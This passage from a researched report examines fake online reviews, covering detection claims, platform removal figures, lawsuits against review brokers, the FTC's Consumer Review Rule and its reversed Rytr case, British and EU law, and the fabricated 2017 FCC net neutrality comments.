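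The company says that generated reviews grew by 80 percent a month from June 2023. Growth may have been that fast for a few months, but hardly for the whole 18 months to December 2024. At that rate, the monthly number would have multiplied nearly 40,000 times. For the total to reach 2.3 million, only about 26 generated reviews could have appeared in June 2023, out of a sample of tens of millions. Yet the company also said, according to ABC News, that they were already arriving in large numbers in mid-2023.

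DoubleVerify's cases are the clearest examples of generated text used in fraud. Some of the app reviews contained phrases such as "I am a language model", which a person would have little reason to write. The apps included magnifying glasses and flashlights aimed at older people, and games that promised children free coins. Some installed software that silently played audio advertisements in the background, so that the app's maker could charge advertisers for listeners who did not exist. Good reviews helped persuade people to install the apps and advertisers to trust them.

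It is fairly clear here that the reviewers were fake, that a language model wrote at least some of the text, and that the app makers were responsible. Lazzaro reports that some makers generated the reviews themselves and others hired gig workers to do it.

The size of the problem is much less clear. DoubleVerify found more than three times as many apps with generated reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023, but did not give the share of all apps or reviews. It identified generated reviews partly by phrases that recurred across many reviews, which templates also produce. *The Hidden Threat of AI-Powered Fake App Reviews* (DoubleVerify, 2025) describes a television streaming app half of whose reviews were fake. The signs included five-star ratings attached to comments like "not quite there yet" and reviews in which every word began with a capital letter. These signs are good reason to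 suspect that one person or group was behind the reviews, but poor evidence that a language model wrote them.

### What review websites report

Companies that run review websites have data that outside researchers lack, such as sign-in activity and links between accounts. They publish counts of what they remove, but the counts are hard to compare.

Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023 (Amazon, 2024) and more than 275 million in 2024, according to its account of its work with other review websites. For 2025, it says only "hundreds of millions". Amazon does not say how many reviews customers submitted, so the percentage it blocked can't be calculated. Google's figures, from *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), cover all reviews that break Google's rules, including fakes.

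TechInformed reported that Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90 percent of them automatically. 9Colonne, an Italian news agency, put this at 7.4 percent of the year's reviews. Removals rose to 7.8 million in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility*. Tripadvisor (2025) and Yelp give separate counts of suspected machine-generated reviews.

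| Website | Year | Reviews | Removed or blocked | Suspected generated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 2025 | Over 1 billion published | 292 million | No count | Samantaray |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 31.1 million submitted | 2.7 million as fraudulent (8.7%) | 214,000 (0.7%) | Tripadvisor |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 61 million posted | 4.5 million as fake (7.4%) | No count | 9Colonne |
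| Yelp | 2025 | About 22 million submitted | 11% removed by staff | Nearly 500,000 (2.3%) | Yelp |

Tripadvisor's figures give the best idea of how many reviews a website stops before publication. Its software rejected 7.3 percent of submissions outright and sent another 4.9 percent to human moderators. Trustpilot's 90 percent is a different measure, because software can also remove a review after publication.

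The counts of generated reviews are small, and a generated review isn't necessarily fake. Yelp prohibits reviewers from using outside AI tools, so the half a million generated reviews it counted may include many from honest customers. Becky Foley, Tripadvisor's head of trust and safety, says in NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* that most AI-written reviews are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who want to polish their writing. She gave no figures, but Tripadvisor can compare the accounts that post these reviews with those of known fraudsters. Tripadvisor still removes the reviews, to avoid what Foley calls "a sea of sameness".

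Tripadvisor says owners, employees and others connected to a business wrote 54 percent of the fake reviews it caught, to improve the business's ranking. Reviews from paid suppliers made up 2.1 percent, or about 57,000, according to PhocusWire. That share may be small because such reviews are rare or because professionals are harder to catch.

### Why removals do not measure how many reviews are fake

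The number of reviews a website removes depends on how many are fake, how many of those it finds and how many honest reviews it removes by mistake. The total alone therefore doesn't show how common fake reviews are. For example, two websites could each remove 68,000 of a million reviews, including 2 percent of the honest ones, even if one had more fakes than the other and caught a smaller share of them.

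| | Hotel website | Restaurant website |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews submitted | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Fake reviews removed | 50,000 | 49,000 |
| Honest reviews removed | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Total removed | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| Fake reviews still visible | 50,000 | 1,000 |

A customer cares about the last row, which no website can report because it would have to recognise the fakes it missed.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Tripadvisor's share of fake reviews was about 4 percent in 2022 and 6.3 percent in 2023, according to PhocusWire's *Tripadvisor blocks record 2 million fake reviews in 2023*. It reached 8.7 percent in 2024. Foley says in the NBC DFW article that this does not mean the number of fake reviews doubled. Tripadvisor had become stricter about reviews written in return for rewards, and its detection had improved.

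Yelp's staff removed 3 percent of reviews in 2024, according to the company's report for that year, and 11 percent in 2025, but much of the increase may have come from phone scams rather than from more restaurants buying praise. In 2025 Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts, more than twice as many as the year before, mainly because of a wave of scammers who advertised fake airline phone lines. When Yelp closes an account, it also removes that account's reviews.

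Fake reviews can be crude and still stay online. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found a business with 4.9 stars from 974 reviews on Trustpilot, even though Trustpilot had put a warning about misleading behaviour on the business's page. Of the business's five-star ratings, 91 percent came from people who had never reviewed anything else. In the same investigation, Which? found two reviewers who had posted the same French text within two days of each other. It translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!"

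Websites also have mixed incentives to look harder for fake reviews. Gandhi and colleagues found that fake reviews ultimately harm Amazon, but according to UCLA Anderson Review's account of their study, quietly removing them is the policy that costs Amazon the most revenue in the short run.

### The claim that 30 percent of reviews are fake

None of the counts above supports the common claim that about 30 percent of online reviews are fake, and the claim's origin is unclear. The Transparency Company has an interest in a high number, but its estimate is less than half that figure and covers only three kinds of service.

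*31.5% of Holiday Shopping Reviews Are Likely Fake, New Study Reveals*, a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, describes an analysis of tens of thousands of reviews on Amazon, Best Buy and Walmart by Originality.ai, which sells a detector. The company's software classified 31.5 percent of the reviews as likely AI-generated, which the headline changed to "likely fake". The figure is about ten times Pangram's for Amazon. The two companies examined different products and periods, but a gap of that size suggests that their detectors use different criteria to identify generated text.

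Another Originality.ai study gives reason for caution about the company's numbers. *Fake AI TripAdvisor Reviews Increased by 137% from 2019 to 2024* begins its count more than three years before ChatGPT, when people wrote practically all reviews. Nearly everything the detector flagged in 2019 was therefore probably a false positive. The 2024 level was 2.37 times the 2019 level, so if the detector's error rate stayed the same, false positives would account for about 42 percent of the 2024 level (1 ÷ 2.37).

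AARP, the American organisation for older people, cites a much lower figure from the World Economic Forum, which found that an average of 4 percent of reviews on websites such as Tripadvisor, Yelp, Trustpilot and Amazon were fake. If that average comes from what the websites caught, it leaves out the fake reviews they missed and is closer to a minimum.

The true share is unknown and probably differs a great deal between websites and kinds of product. Exaggerating it hurts honest sellers. UCLA Anderson Review reports that they suffer more from shoppers' mistrust than from the fake reviews themselves, because mistrust forces them to cut prices to compete with worse products.

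### Lawsuits against review brokers

Websites can remove a fake review or penalise the business that bought it. Tripadvisor lowers such businesses in its rankings for a year. Brokers often have no account to close, so the companies that run the sites take them to court.

Amazon first sued review brokers in 2015. By its own count, it took legal action against more than 150 "bad actors" in the United States, China and Europe in 2023. Amazon (2024) lists its 2024 cases, which involve brokers selling a range of services. Dragon-Dealz.com allegedly arranged refunds for reviewers, much like the Facebook groups. Lotstrade ran a searchable database of products on the same terms. AMZ Mastery sold reviews and "Helpful" votes, which push a review up the page. Another website sold clicks on the "Report" button beside negative reviews, in the hope that Amazon would remove them.

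Most of these descriptions are Amazon's allegations, but some cases have ended in judgments. In March 2024 a Washington state court ordered the operators of Auction Sentinel, who had sold fake "verified" feedback about sellers, to give up their profits. Amazon now owns the website's address. According to Amazon's account of its work with other review websites, a Milan court shut down Realreviews.it the same year and permanently banned its operator from similar business.

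Brokers often sell fake reviews for several websites, so the companies that run those sites have begun to sue together. In October 2024 Amazon and Google filed parallel lawsuits against Bigboostup.com, which sold fake reviews for both. In 2025 Amazon and Tripadvisor jointly sued Comprarerecensioni.it in Milan. In July 2025 Amazon and the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates businesses, sued the operators of Skitsolutionbd.com. According to Amazon's *Second joint lawsuit with Better Business Bureau targets fake review brokers*, that website offered "Five Star Amazon Verified Reviews" and fake negative reviews of competitors. The economists saw no such attacks in the Facebook groups.

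Amazon does not mention language models in its descriptions of these cases. The brokers sold access to reviewers, accounts and votes, which a seller using a chatbot to write reviews would still need.

Amazon credits its legal action with helping to shut down more than 100 websites connected to fake reviews and scams in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Recasts Marketplace Fraud as a Broader Trust Problem*. Such closures may not last. EcomCrew, a blog for online sellers, disputes one of Amazon's earlier claimed successes in *Amazon's Claimed to Shut Down Fake Review Brokers But They Didn't*, after its writers visited a broker that was supposed to have closed. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* found that Facebook had taken down most of more than 100 review groups in 2021 after an Amazon lawsuit, but Osborne found the trade still running there five years later.

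## The law on fake reviews, and the case against the writing tool Rytr

Fake reviews were illegal in the United States long before any rule dealt with them specifically. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC had used it against invented reviews. However, a first violation of Section 5 did not normally lead to a fine. The Consumer Review Rule (16 CFR Part 465), in effect since 21 October 2024, allows the FTC to ask a court for civil penalties.

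The rule applies to businesses that write, buy or spread fake reviews, whether a person or a language model wrote them. In a 2024 case against a writing tool called Rytr, the FTC took the position that a company can also break the law just by selling software that generates reviews. It reversed that position in December 2025.

### What the rule bans

The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to suspected violators, includes the full text of the rule. These are its main prohibitions:

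| Section | What a business may not do | Must it have known? |
|---|---|---|
| 465.2(a) | Write, create or sell a fake or false review or testimonial | No such condition |
| 465.2(b) | Buy a fake or false review of its own business or products, or spread such a testimonial | Knew or should have known |
| 465.2(c) | Get such a review from its staff, or their close relatives, for another company's website | Knew or should have known |
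| 465.4 | Reward people for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative | No such condition |
| 465.5 | Use reviews or testimonials by insiders who hide their connection | In some situations |
| 465.6 | Pass off a review website it controls as independent | No such condition |
| 465.7 | Use threats to stop a review, or hide bad reviews while claiming to show all or most of them | Only for false public accusations |
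| 465.8 | Buy or sell fake followers, views or likes | Knew or should have known |

A star rating without words counts as a review. A testimonial is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take for a customer's own opinion. Buying a review means giving anything of value in exchange for it, such as a discount, a contest entry or another review, so two restaurant owners who agree to praise each other in reviews are buying them.

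Section 465.4 closely fits the Facebook trade in Amazon reviews. A seller who refunds the price of a humidifier in return for five stars breaks the rule even if the recruit likes the humidifier, because the offence is making the refund conditional on a positive review. The condition can also be implied, as when a seller writes "tell everyone how much you love it and we'll refund you" without mentioning stars.

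The rule also covers attacks on competitors. A business may not write a fake review of anyone's product, but the ban on buying fake reviews covers only reviews of the buyer's own business and products. A restaurant that paid for one-star reviews of the restaurant next door would instead break section 465.4, which bans paying for reviews that express a particular opinion.

The rule does not mention language models, but when the FTC announced it in August 2024, the agency gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example of reviews by people who do not exist. A hotel that has a chatbot write positive reviews by invented guests therefore breaks section 465.2(a), just as it would if the receptionist had written them.

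The FTC left Section 465.3 of its final rule empty. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC discusses using that section against businesses that move reviews from one product to another, which is one way to get a misleading "Verified Purchase" label. Without the section, the FTC would have to pursue this practice under the older ban on deception, without the new penalties.

The rule also has no bearing on comments to government agencies, and New York relied on other laws for its settlements over fake comments.

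### Who is liable, and for how much

The phrase "knew or should have known" prevents a business from escaping liability by not asking questions. For example, a dentist who sees twelve patients a month might hire a marketing agency that promises forty patient reviews by Friday. If forty reviews appear, the dentist should have known that most were fake. The agency that wrote them is liable under section 465.2(a), which does not include the phrase.

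A broker that sells fake reviews is also liable under section 465.2(a). It is less clear whether the people it recruits to write them are liable. Section 465.2 applies to businesses, which by definition include individuals who sell products or services, but a shopper who posts a review in exchange for a free humidifier is an unlikely target.

Sections 465.2(b) and (c) have exceptions for two ordinary practices. Under these exceptions, a business that invites all its customers to post reviews is not responsible if some of them lie, and a website is not responsible merely for displaying reviews that consumers submit. The rule therefore does not require Amazon or Yelp to look for fake reviews. Websites report removing hundreds of millions of fake reviews, which they do mostly under their own policies.

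Only the government can enforce the rule. The FTC confirms in its answers to businesses that private parties can't sue under it, so a hotel that loses guests to a competitor with fake reviews has to rely on other laws or report the competitor, and the government may not act on the report.

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. Agencies normally raise such penalties for inflation every January, but *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, from the White House budget office (OMB), called off the 2026 increase. Another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026) attributes the cancellation to the lack of a consumer price figure for October 2025. In July 2026, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the government's online version of the regulations, still listed $53,088.

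If a court counted each of 100 fake reviews as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million, though the court could set a much lower amount. To obtain any penalty, the FTC has to show that the business knew the rule prohibited its conduct, or that the circumstances imply it knew. A business that has already received a warning letter will find it hard to claim it didn't know.

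### Enforcement since 2024

The first company the FTC accused of breaking the rule appears to have been Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities and credit repair programs. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the accusation concerned testimonials that hid the speakers' employment ties. Using a language model to write the testimonials would have made no difference to that accusation. The FTC later announced a settlement that banned the defendants from selling either kind of program.

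On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls the letters the first public enforcement of the rule, although the Growth Cave case came earlier. Each company had five business days to explain how it would comply. The FTC also told the companies to remove problematic reviews from their own websites if necessary, and to make their best effort to get them removed from other websites.

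The template leaves a space to describe each company's conduct. Its example is a company that paid employees for five-star reviews from their friends and family, and obtained reviews from people who had never been customers. Another passage addresses "multi-office practice groups", from which DLA Piper infers that some recipients may be law firms or medical offices. The template does not mention generated text, though an individual letter could have.

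#### TruHeight

TruHeight, a Las Vegas company legally called Vanilla Chip LLC, sells gummies, capsules and protein shakes that supposedly make children and teenagers taller. The FTC announced its case in April 2026 and issued the final version of its *Complaint* in July. According to the complaint, the company's main evidence that its products worked was its own study of 32 participants, which it supplemented with reviews.

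Some of those reviews came from customers. In 2021 and 2022, TruHeight offered a free product to people who posted a five-star review on Amazon and sent a screenshot of it. From December 2023, it offered a 10 percent discount for a five-star review with a picture on its own website. TruHeight's employees had written many of the several thousand five-star reviews on that website without having used the products. In one fake review, a parent reported that a daughter had grown about three inches in four months.

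The company also hired a contractor to run about 176 Facebook and Instagram profiles that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The profiles commented on TruHeight's posts and replied to users who had reacted to them. In October 2023 Eden Stelmach, one of the two owners, complained by email that the platforms had suspended almost 50 of them in a week and that people were recognising others as bots. The contractor answered that 97 were still working and that ChatGPT was writing the comments. The contractor also said that only 15 comments in 100 were getting flagged, and considered this quite good.

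That email is much better evidence of generated text than a detector's result, since it comes from the people who ran the campaign. It also shows that accounts were scarcer than comments. The campaign had lost 79 of its 176 accounts within about five months, while ChatGPT could supply as many comments as anyone wanted. But the email is evidence only about the comments on social media. The FTC said employees wrote the reviews on TruHeight's website and did not mention a language model.

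The case does not test how the Consumer Review Rule applies to generated text. The FTC included the bot comments only in a charge under the FTC Act. Its two charges under the rule concern the employees' reviews and the discounts, and cover only conduct after 21 October 2024. The exchange about ChatGPT took place a year before that date.

TruHeight and its owners settled. The final order the FTC announced imposes a $4 million judgment, but they have to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest. It also forbids them to invent reviewers or pay for reviews that express a particular opinion. Stelmach told the trade publication NutraIngredients that the company had cooperated fully and would not appeal (*FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims*, 2026).

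#### Premium Home Service

In May 2026 the US Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago that had allegedly posed as thousands of local repair firms. Their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses the company of creating online profiles for nonexistent electricians, plumbers and heating engineers. The address of one supposed electrician in Texas was a donut shop. Callers reached representatives, mostly overseas, who then tried to find someone willing to do the job. The plaintiffs say more than 100,000 customers paid tens of millions of dollars in total.

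Fake reviews made the invented firms look reputable and pushed real complaints down the page. In or around January 2024, a reviewer named "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 electrical contractors around the country, all invented by Premium Home Service. A reply from one supposed owner thanked him as "James". Of 142 reviews of the company's app in Google's store, 61 were five-star reviews from accounts that appear to have been created in the same month.

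Smith's reviews repeat the same praise in slightly different sentences. They call the team "highly skilled" and usually punctual, and credit it with expertise and either professionalism or reliability. A chatbot, a template or a person could have produced those variations, and the plaintiffs do not mention a language model in their account of the reviews. They can make their case without showing that one was used, because Premium Home Service has no record of a customer called Lance Smith, and they say the company admitted knowing that outside suppliers had created reviews that did not come from real customers.

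The plaintiffs are asking for civil penalties under the rule. Minnesota's attorney general filed a similar lawsuit at the same time, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

Reviews have since been part of two broader FTC cases. In October 2026 a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation's business, which the FTC accuses of using false promises and deceptive reviews to defraud victims of sextortion. The next month the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle several claims, including that it suppressed negative reviews. Newsroom America's summary of the SHEIN case does not mention generated text, which is not needed to hide genuine reviews.

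### The 2024 case against Rytr

Rytr sells subscriptions to a website that generates text for many purposes. One of its tools, "Testimonial & Review", produced customer reviews from very little input. For example, someone who typed only the name of a garden chair might get a paragraph of invented details about how comfortable it was and how well it had survived the winter, even if they had never sat in it.

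The FTC published its complaint on 25 September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of cases about deceptive uses of AI. It alleged that some subscribers had generated very large numbers of reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports tens of thousands, even within a single month. The FTC's later order mentions only "hundreds or even thousands".

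Even the lower figures are hard to explain by ordinary shopping, since ten thousand reviews in a month would be more than 300 a day. But the FTC did not allege that any of these reviews had appeared on a website, and Rytr itself had not posted any, as JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* points out.

The FTC made two arguments under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Consumer Review Rule was not yet in force, and it would have fit the case poorly because it defines a consumer review as one that someone has submitted and a website has published.

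The FTC's first charge was that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. Under this theory, which lawyers call "means and instrumentalities", a company can break the law without misleading any consumer directly. For example, a factory that sells shops cheap watches with a famous maker's name on them is responsible for the resulting deception, even though only the shops deal with the public.

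The FTC's second argument was that the tool was unfair. A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the FTC's warning of "a glut of fake reviews". Shoppers can hardly avoid being misled by a review they cannot check. The FTC also thought the tool had almost no legitimate use, and so little benefit to weigh against the injury.

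Rytr settled without admitting that it had broken the law, and the FTC approved the final order on 16 December 2024. The order barred Rytr from offering a service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoting any service for that purpose, but allowed it to continue selling a general writing assistant. JD Supra overstates the order by describing it as a ban on any AI product capable of generating reviews, which would cover every general-purpose language model.

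Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that on the majority's reasoning the FTC could also prosecute the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, since people use them to create false advertisements. Holyoak pointed out that the complaint did not show Rytr knew, or should have known, what its subscribers did with the reviews.

### Why the FTC reversed itself

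By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chairman of the FTC, and the majority that had approved the settlement was gone. On 22 December the FTC cancelled the settlement by a vote of two to none. Its reasoning, in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, largely follows the two dissents. Courts and the FTC, it notes, have held suppliers responsible for other people's deception in at least three situations, and the complaint against Rytr did not describe any of them:

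1. The supplier provides deceptive marketing material. Rytr provided a tool, and the complaint did not allege that any subscriber had actually used it to deceive anyone.
2. The product is deceptive by its nature. The complaint itself acknowledged that a customer could use the tool for a first draft of an honest review.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The complaint gave numbers of reviews, but did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use.

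The unfairness argument failed for similar reasons. The FTC now found that the complaint had not shown any likely injury and gave no evidence for its claim that the tool was almost useless to honest people.

The third situation matters most. Ferguson's comparison to pencils is imperfect because Rytr had a separate product for testimonials and a record of what each customer wrote, and a pencil maker has neither. A company that can see one subscriber generate thousands of reviews has some reason to wonder what they are for, and the FTC might have argued that Rytr should have realised what they were for. The FTC did not make that argument in the complaint, and it did not produce any fake review that had reached a shopper. The dissenters therefore had the stronger argument on the complaint as written.

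This may not have been a good reason to cancel a settlement that Rytr had accepted. The FTC can reopen an order when it believes the public interest requires it, but rarely does so on its own initiative. It gave a political reason as well as a legal one. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr decision was the first to carry out this instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

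The FTC argued that an order which corrects no violation protects nobody, so even a small burden is too much. That reasoning would apply even if a defender of the original order called the burden small because Rytr had lost only one of its many tools. Ferguson was more concerned about the precedent, because developers might hesitate to release useful software if they could be liable for anything a customer might do with it.

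### What the reversal leaves in place

Rytr settled in 2024 and agreed to the cancellation in 2025, so no court has ruled on either version of the FTC's argument. Future commissioners could return to the earlier view or bring a stronger case against a different company.

The decision concerned only the supplier of a tool. Businesses that post generated fake reviews are as liable as before, and section 465.2(a) still covers anyone who sells finished fake reviews, whatever software they used. The FTC sent its ten warning letters on the same day it cleared Rytr, and said it would continue to pursue those who use AI to break the law.

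Toolmakers are not fully protected. The FTC accepted that a supplier can be responsible for a customer's unlawful plans if it knows about them. An AI company that advertised its product as a way to write reviews from invented customers would be in a much worse legal position than Rytr.

The TruHeight case shows where the FTC now draws the line in practice. The company's contractor used ChatGPT, but the FTC took action only against TruHeight and its owners. ChatGPT has many honest uses, and nothing in the complaint suggests that its developer, OpenAI, knew about this use. The contractor did know, because its whole job was to run fake profiles, so it would have been a more natural defendant than Rytr under the third situation.

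### Britain and the European Union

British law goes further than American law by making websites responsible for keeping fake reviews out and by covering companies that help others to fake them. Both provisions are in Schedule 20 to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a list of commercial practices that are always unfair. The list took effect in April 2025.

Under the Act, a review is fake if it is presented as reflecting someone's genuine experience but does not. Businesses may not submit fake reviews, commission other people to write them, or hide that a reviewer received an incentive. As in the United States, the law applies regardless of how the review was written.

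In Britain, a website that publishes reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. An American website that only displays customers' reviews has no such duty under the Consumer Review Rule. The British duty does not require a website to catch every fake, but a company that ignored reports of an obviously fake set of reviews would have difficulty defending itself.

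The Act also prohibits offering traders a service that fakes reviews or facilitates faking them, which clearly covers brokers. It might also cover a tool like Rytr's if the seller marketed it to businesses. The prohibition does not mention the supplier's knowledge, which the American case depended on. But a tool that helps real customers write honest reviews does not facilitate anything unlawful, so a British court would have to decide how much honest use is enough to keep a tool outside the prohibition.

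The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British consumer regulator, obtained commitments from Google in January 2025 and from Amazon in June 2025. It had been investigating both companies since 2021 under an older law. Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had boosted their ratings with fake reviews, and to stop those businesses from receiving new reviews for a time. Amazon's commitments included action against sellers who attach a successful product's reviews to a different product, the practice the FTC left out of its rule.

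The CMA can now decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. For a large retailer, that is a far more serious threat than $53,088 per review. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), by the CMA's head of consumer protection, reports that by October 2026 the authority had opened 20 investigations under its new powers, settled seven, and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April. These totals cover all of consumer law, from parking charges to driving lessons, so they don't measure action against fake reviews.

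An annex to the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, and two entries on reviews have applied since May 2022. Point 23c prohibits traders from submitting false reviews to promote products, or commissioning someone else to do so. Point 23b prohibits them from stating that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. A separate provision requires traders that show reviews to tell consumers whether and how they check them.

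The duty in point 23b is weaker than the British one because a website can avoid it by making no claim about where its reviews come from. The website would then have to admit that it does not check them, which may discourage some websites from doing this. Neither point mentions language models or the companies that supply writing tools.

National authorities enforce the directive, so penalties differ by country. When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the trader's annual turnover in those countries. The European Commission has also been preparing the Digital Fairness Act. Its 2025 public consultation on the act dealt mainly with manipulative website design, addictive features and undisclosed advertising by influencers.

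## The net neutrality comments of 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging extra for priority. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates broadband, adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 and proposed to repeal them in 2017. It received about 22 million comments on the proposal, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The people behind the fake comments used copied sentences, templates and lists of names, before language models were good enough to help.

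The attorney general, Letitia James, published these findings in May 2021, after an investigation that had begun in 2017. The fake comments came from three sources, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021):

| Source | Fake comments | Wanted | Names | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband industry campaign | Over 8.5 million | Repeal | Real people who had not agreed | Broadband for America |
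| A 19-year-old student in California | Over 7.7 million | To keep the rules | Invented | No known client |
| Unidentified | Over 1.6 million | To keep the rules | Fake, many with foreign addresses | Unknown |

These add up to about 17.8 million. MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments Against Net Neutrality* gives the same figures for the student and the unidentified group. Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* attributes 9.3 million to the student, apparently by adding the unidentified group's comments to the student's.

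More of the fake comments therefore supported the rules than opposed them. But only the industry campaign is known to have been commercial, and it did more harm to individuals because it used real people's names. One comment for repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had been dead for seven years. Sarah Reeves of Oregon, who supported net neutrality, found comments against it under her own name and her late mother's. The FCC offered no way to remove them.

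### From the client to the copied names

The client was Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, Comcast and several trade groups. Three of the country's largest broadband companies supplied most of the money, but James did not name them. According to emails that investigators obtained, the companies wanted a show of public support, along with press outreach and filings by economists, to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wanted Pai to be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

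On paper, this was a lawful mass comment campaign:

1. Broadband for America paid a lobbying firm to run it.
2. The lobbying firm hired lead generators, some of them through other consultants and intermediaries.
3. The lead generators would invite people to join. About 80 percent of the comments were to come from "co-registration", in which the invitation appears beside a marketing offer, such as discounted children's films or a free trial of a male enhancement product. Online advertisements would bring in the rest.
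4. The FCC would receive a comment in the name of each person who agreed.

Nearly every lead generator made up people's consent instead of asking for it, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Fluent, the largest supplier, provided about 4.8 million comments and, according to investigators, "never asked a single person for their consent". The usual method was to copy names and addresses the company already had, which could come from online sweepstakes entries, and report that those people had joined the campaign against net neutrality.

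The client was sometimes several contracts away from the fabrication. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, published two years before James's findings, traced one such chain. Broadband for America hired the political strategist Ralph Reed, of Century Strategies. Reed brought in Media Bridge, a Virginia consultancy, which hired LCX Digital, a small California advertising agency. LCX claimed its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign up. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, investigators found that none had.

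### A template with 3.5 billion versions

Many of the comments for repeal were plain copies. One statement, which accused the rules of "smothering innovation", appeared word for word over 800,000 times, as Quartz found. Another 1.3 million comments looked as if different people had written them, but someone had produced them from a template with interchangeable phrases. Parts of two of these comments show how it worked:

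| Slot | First comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Dear Mr. Pai | Dear Commissioners |
| Request | I strongly urge | I want to urge |
| Action | undo | overturn |
| Target | President Obama's decision | Obama's order |
| Complaint | take over broadband | control the Internet |

The template had around 20 slots, and Quartz calculated that with three options in each it could produce 3²⁰ different comments, or about 3.5 billion. A program that picked 1.3 million of these at random would produce only about 240 matching pairs, and almost certainly no text three times. Jeff Kao, the data scientist who discovered the real comments, saw some texts twice but none more often, which fits this pattern.

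Software that looks for identical texts would miss such a campaign, so Kao grouped the comments by meaning, as he explained on HackerNoon (2017). He first removed exact copies, which reduced the 22 million comments to about 3 million different texts. He then used software that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways, and averaged the lists for the words in each comment. Since "citizens" and "people" have similar lists, swapping one for the other barely changes the average.

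A second program grouped comments with similar averages and found nearly 150 groups. The comments in the largest group for repeal varied in wording but had nearly the same tone and argument. When Kao lined them up, he could see the slots where the wording changed.

An honest form letter also produces a group of similar comments, especially if senders edit it. The pattern of variation exposed this campaign, because more than a million people would not independently write the same sentences in the same order, each with a different combination of synonyms. Kao also found about 100,000 comments built from one template on the other side of the debate. In the Idaho experiment two years later, Weiss used a language model, so the comments had no fixed slots where synonyms had been swapped.

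### Matching the names to a data breach

The template showed that a program had assembled the comments, but not whether the people named on them had agreed. Their contact details provided better evidence of that.

The FCC had let organisations upload comments in bulk, and its records showed who had uploaded them. One group of 1.9 million comments came from Media Bridge and included the ones Kao had found. BuzzFeed News checked a large sample of the group's email addresses against known data breaches, and 94 percent appeared in a single breach, a leak of millions of people's details from a company called Modern Business Solutions. For the other large uploaders, the share found in that breach was at most 50 percent.

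Media Bridge denied any fraud and argued that a high match rate suggests the addresses are genuine, since most Americans appear in some breached database. That would explain matches spread across many breaches, but not so many concentrated in one. The comments also reproduced oddities in the stolen records, including a street address with underscores instead of spaces and a commenter named Luke Skywalker of Marietta, Georgia.

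Most of the remaining 6 percent seemed to come from an older campaign. In 2016 about 100,000 comments had opposed an FCC proposal on cable boxes, and 99.9 percent of the same names and addresses reappeared a year later in comments on net neutrality. An honest campaign could hardly have persuaded nearly all of those people to comment again on a different subject. The attorney general's investigators also concluded that LCX had copied about 1.4 million identities from the breach and reused about 100,000 from the earlier campaign.

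### What 49 cents bought

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the comments:

$4,200,000 ÷ 8,500,000 comments = about $0.49 per comment

The industry spent a total of $8.2 million through Broadband for America to oppose net neutrality, according to Inven Global's *Report reveals Broadband for America's secret campaign to target FCC*. About half of that went on comments. If the comment budget also covered the half a million fake letters the campaign sent to Congress, the average was about 47 cents per message.

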